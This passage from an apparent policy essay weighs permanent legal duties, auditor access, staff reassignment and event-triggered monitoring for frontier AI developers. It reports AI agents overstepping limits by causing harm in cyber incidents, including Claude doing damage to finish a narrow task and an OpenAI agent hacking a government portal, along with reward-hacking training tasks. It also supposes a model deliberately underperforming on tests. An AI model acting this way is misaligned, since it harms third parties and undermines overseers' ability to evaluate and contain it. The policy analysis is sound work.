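Monitoring also does not remove the cause of incidents. Anthropic concluded that in its cyber incidents, Claude tended to misread evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company suspects that flawed training tasks, which reward cheating, contributed. During its freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and restored them only after repairing them. Such repairs are slow, routine work on models that may be months from release, so a payment limited to the weeks around a launch would come too late for them.

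Nobody knows how many similar incidents remain undiscovered. OpenAI and Anthropic found theirs by searching old records, and a company that has not searched would look safer than either. The Australian government is investigating why its own systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### Slow rules, scarce inspectors and rare peaks

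These incidents support permanent duties over payments for release windows, but legal duties change slowly. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about a year and a half before it takes effect, which is long enough for two or three adaptation buffers to open and close. From January 2027, a California agency must review each year which models and companies SB 53 covers, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The duties may also miss dangerous models, because as training gets cheaper, a model below the computing threshold may become as dangerous as today's most capable models.

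Some duties also encourage box-ticking. The report California requires at release includes the company's web address and the languages the model supports. The summary of risk assessments is more useful, but developers can publish it on release day, too late for outsiders to prepare or for anyone to fix a flaw before launch.

The cost to small firms is a weaker objection to these laws than it would be to a rule requiring every developer to employ a round-the-clock monitoring team. A frontier developer with revenue below California's $500 million line mainly has to publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents. The exemption carries a risk, however, because a small company can also release a dangerous model, and SB 53 acknowledges that this may eventually call for more legislation.

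Safety rules need good inspectors to enforce them, and those are hard to find. A draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators then dropped the audit requirement. Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement, but no American law gives them a right of access. Public money might achieve more if it were spent on training auditors than if it were paid to developers, because without auditors, regulators enforcing a stricter law would have to rely on what the companies told them.

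A constant standard also does not provide extra staff for a rare emergency. A company that keeps just enough staff to comply in a quiet month will have too few in a crisis. Large developers can partly solve this themselves by reassigning staff. From April 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

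Nobody paid Anthropic to do this. A law could require every large developer to keep a plan for transferring product engineers in this way and practise it once a year, which would cost far less than a permanent reserve. This requirement wouldn't help a volunteer software project, which has no product engineers to move.

A law can also impose stricter duties when a specified event occurs. For example, when a developer's model first breaks into a hardened test network, the developer might have to monitor all of its agents in real time until an outside evaluator confirms that the developer's containment works. Unlike a duty that starts at release, this one would apply to internal models, and legislators would not need to pass a new law for each advance. Company frameworks already use thresholds of this kind, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe theirs, but each company sets its own.

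A developer could delay testing to avoid the stricter duty, and a model might deliberately perform badly on the test. The law would therefore have to set when tests take place, such as every two months during training, and let someone other than the developer run them. A small company whose model reached the threshold would also need trained staff almost immediately, and many such companies would struggle to find or afford them. A readiness payment could help if the company received it early enough to hire staff before then.
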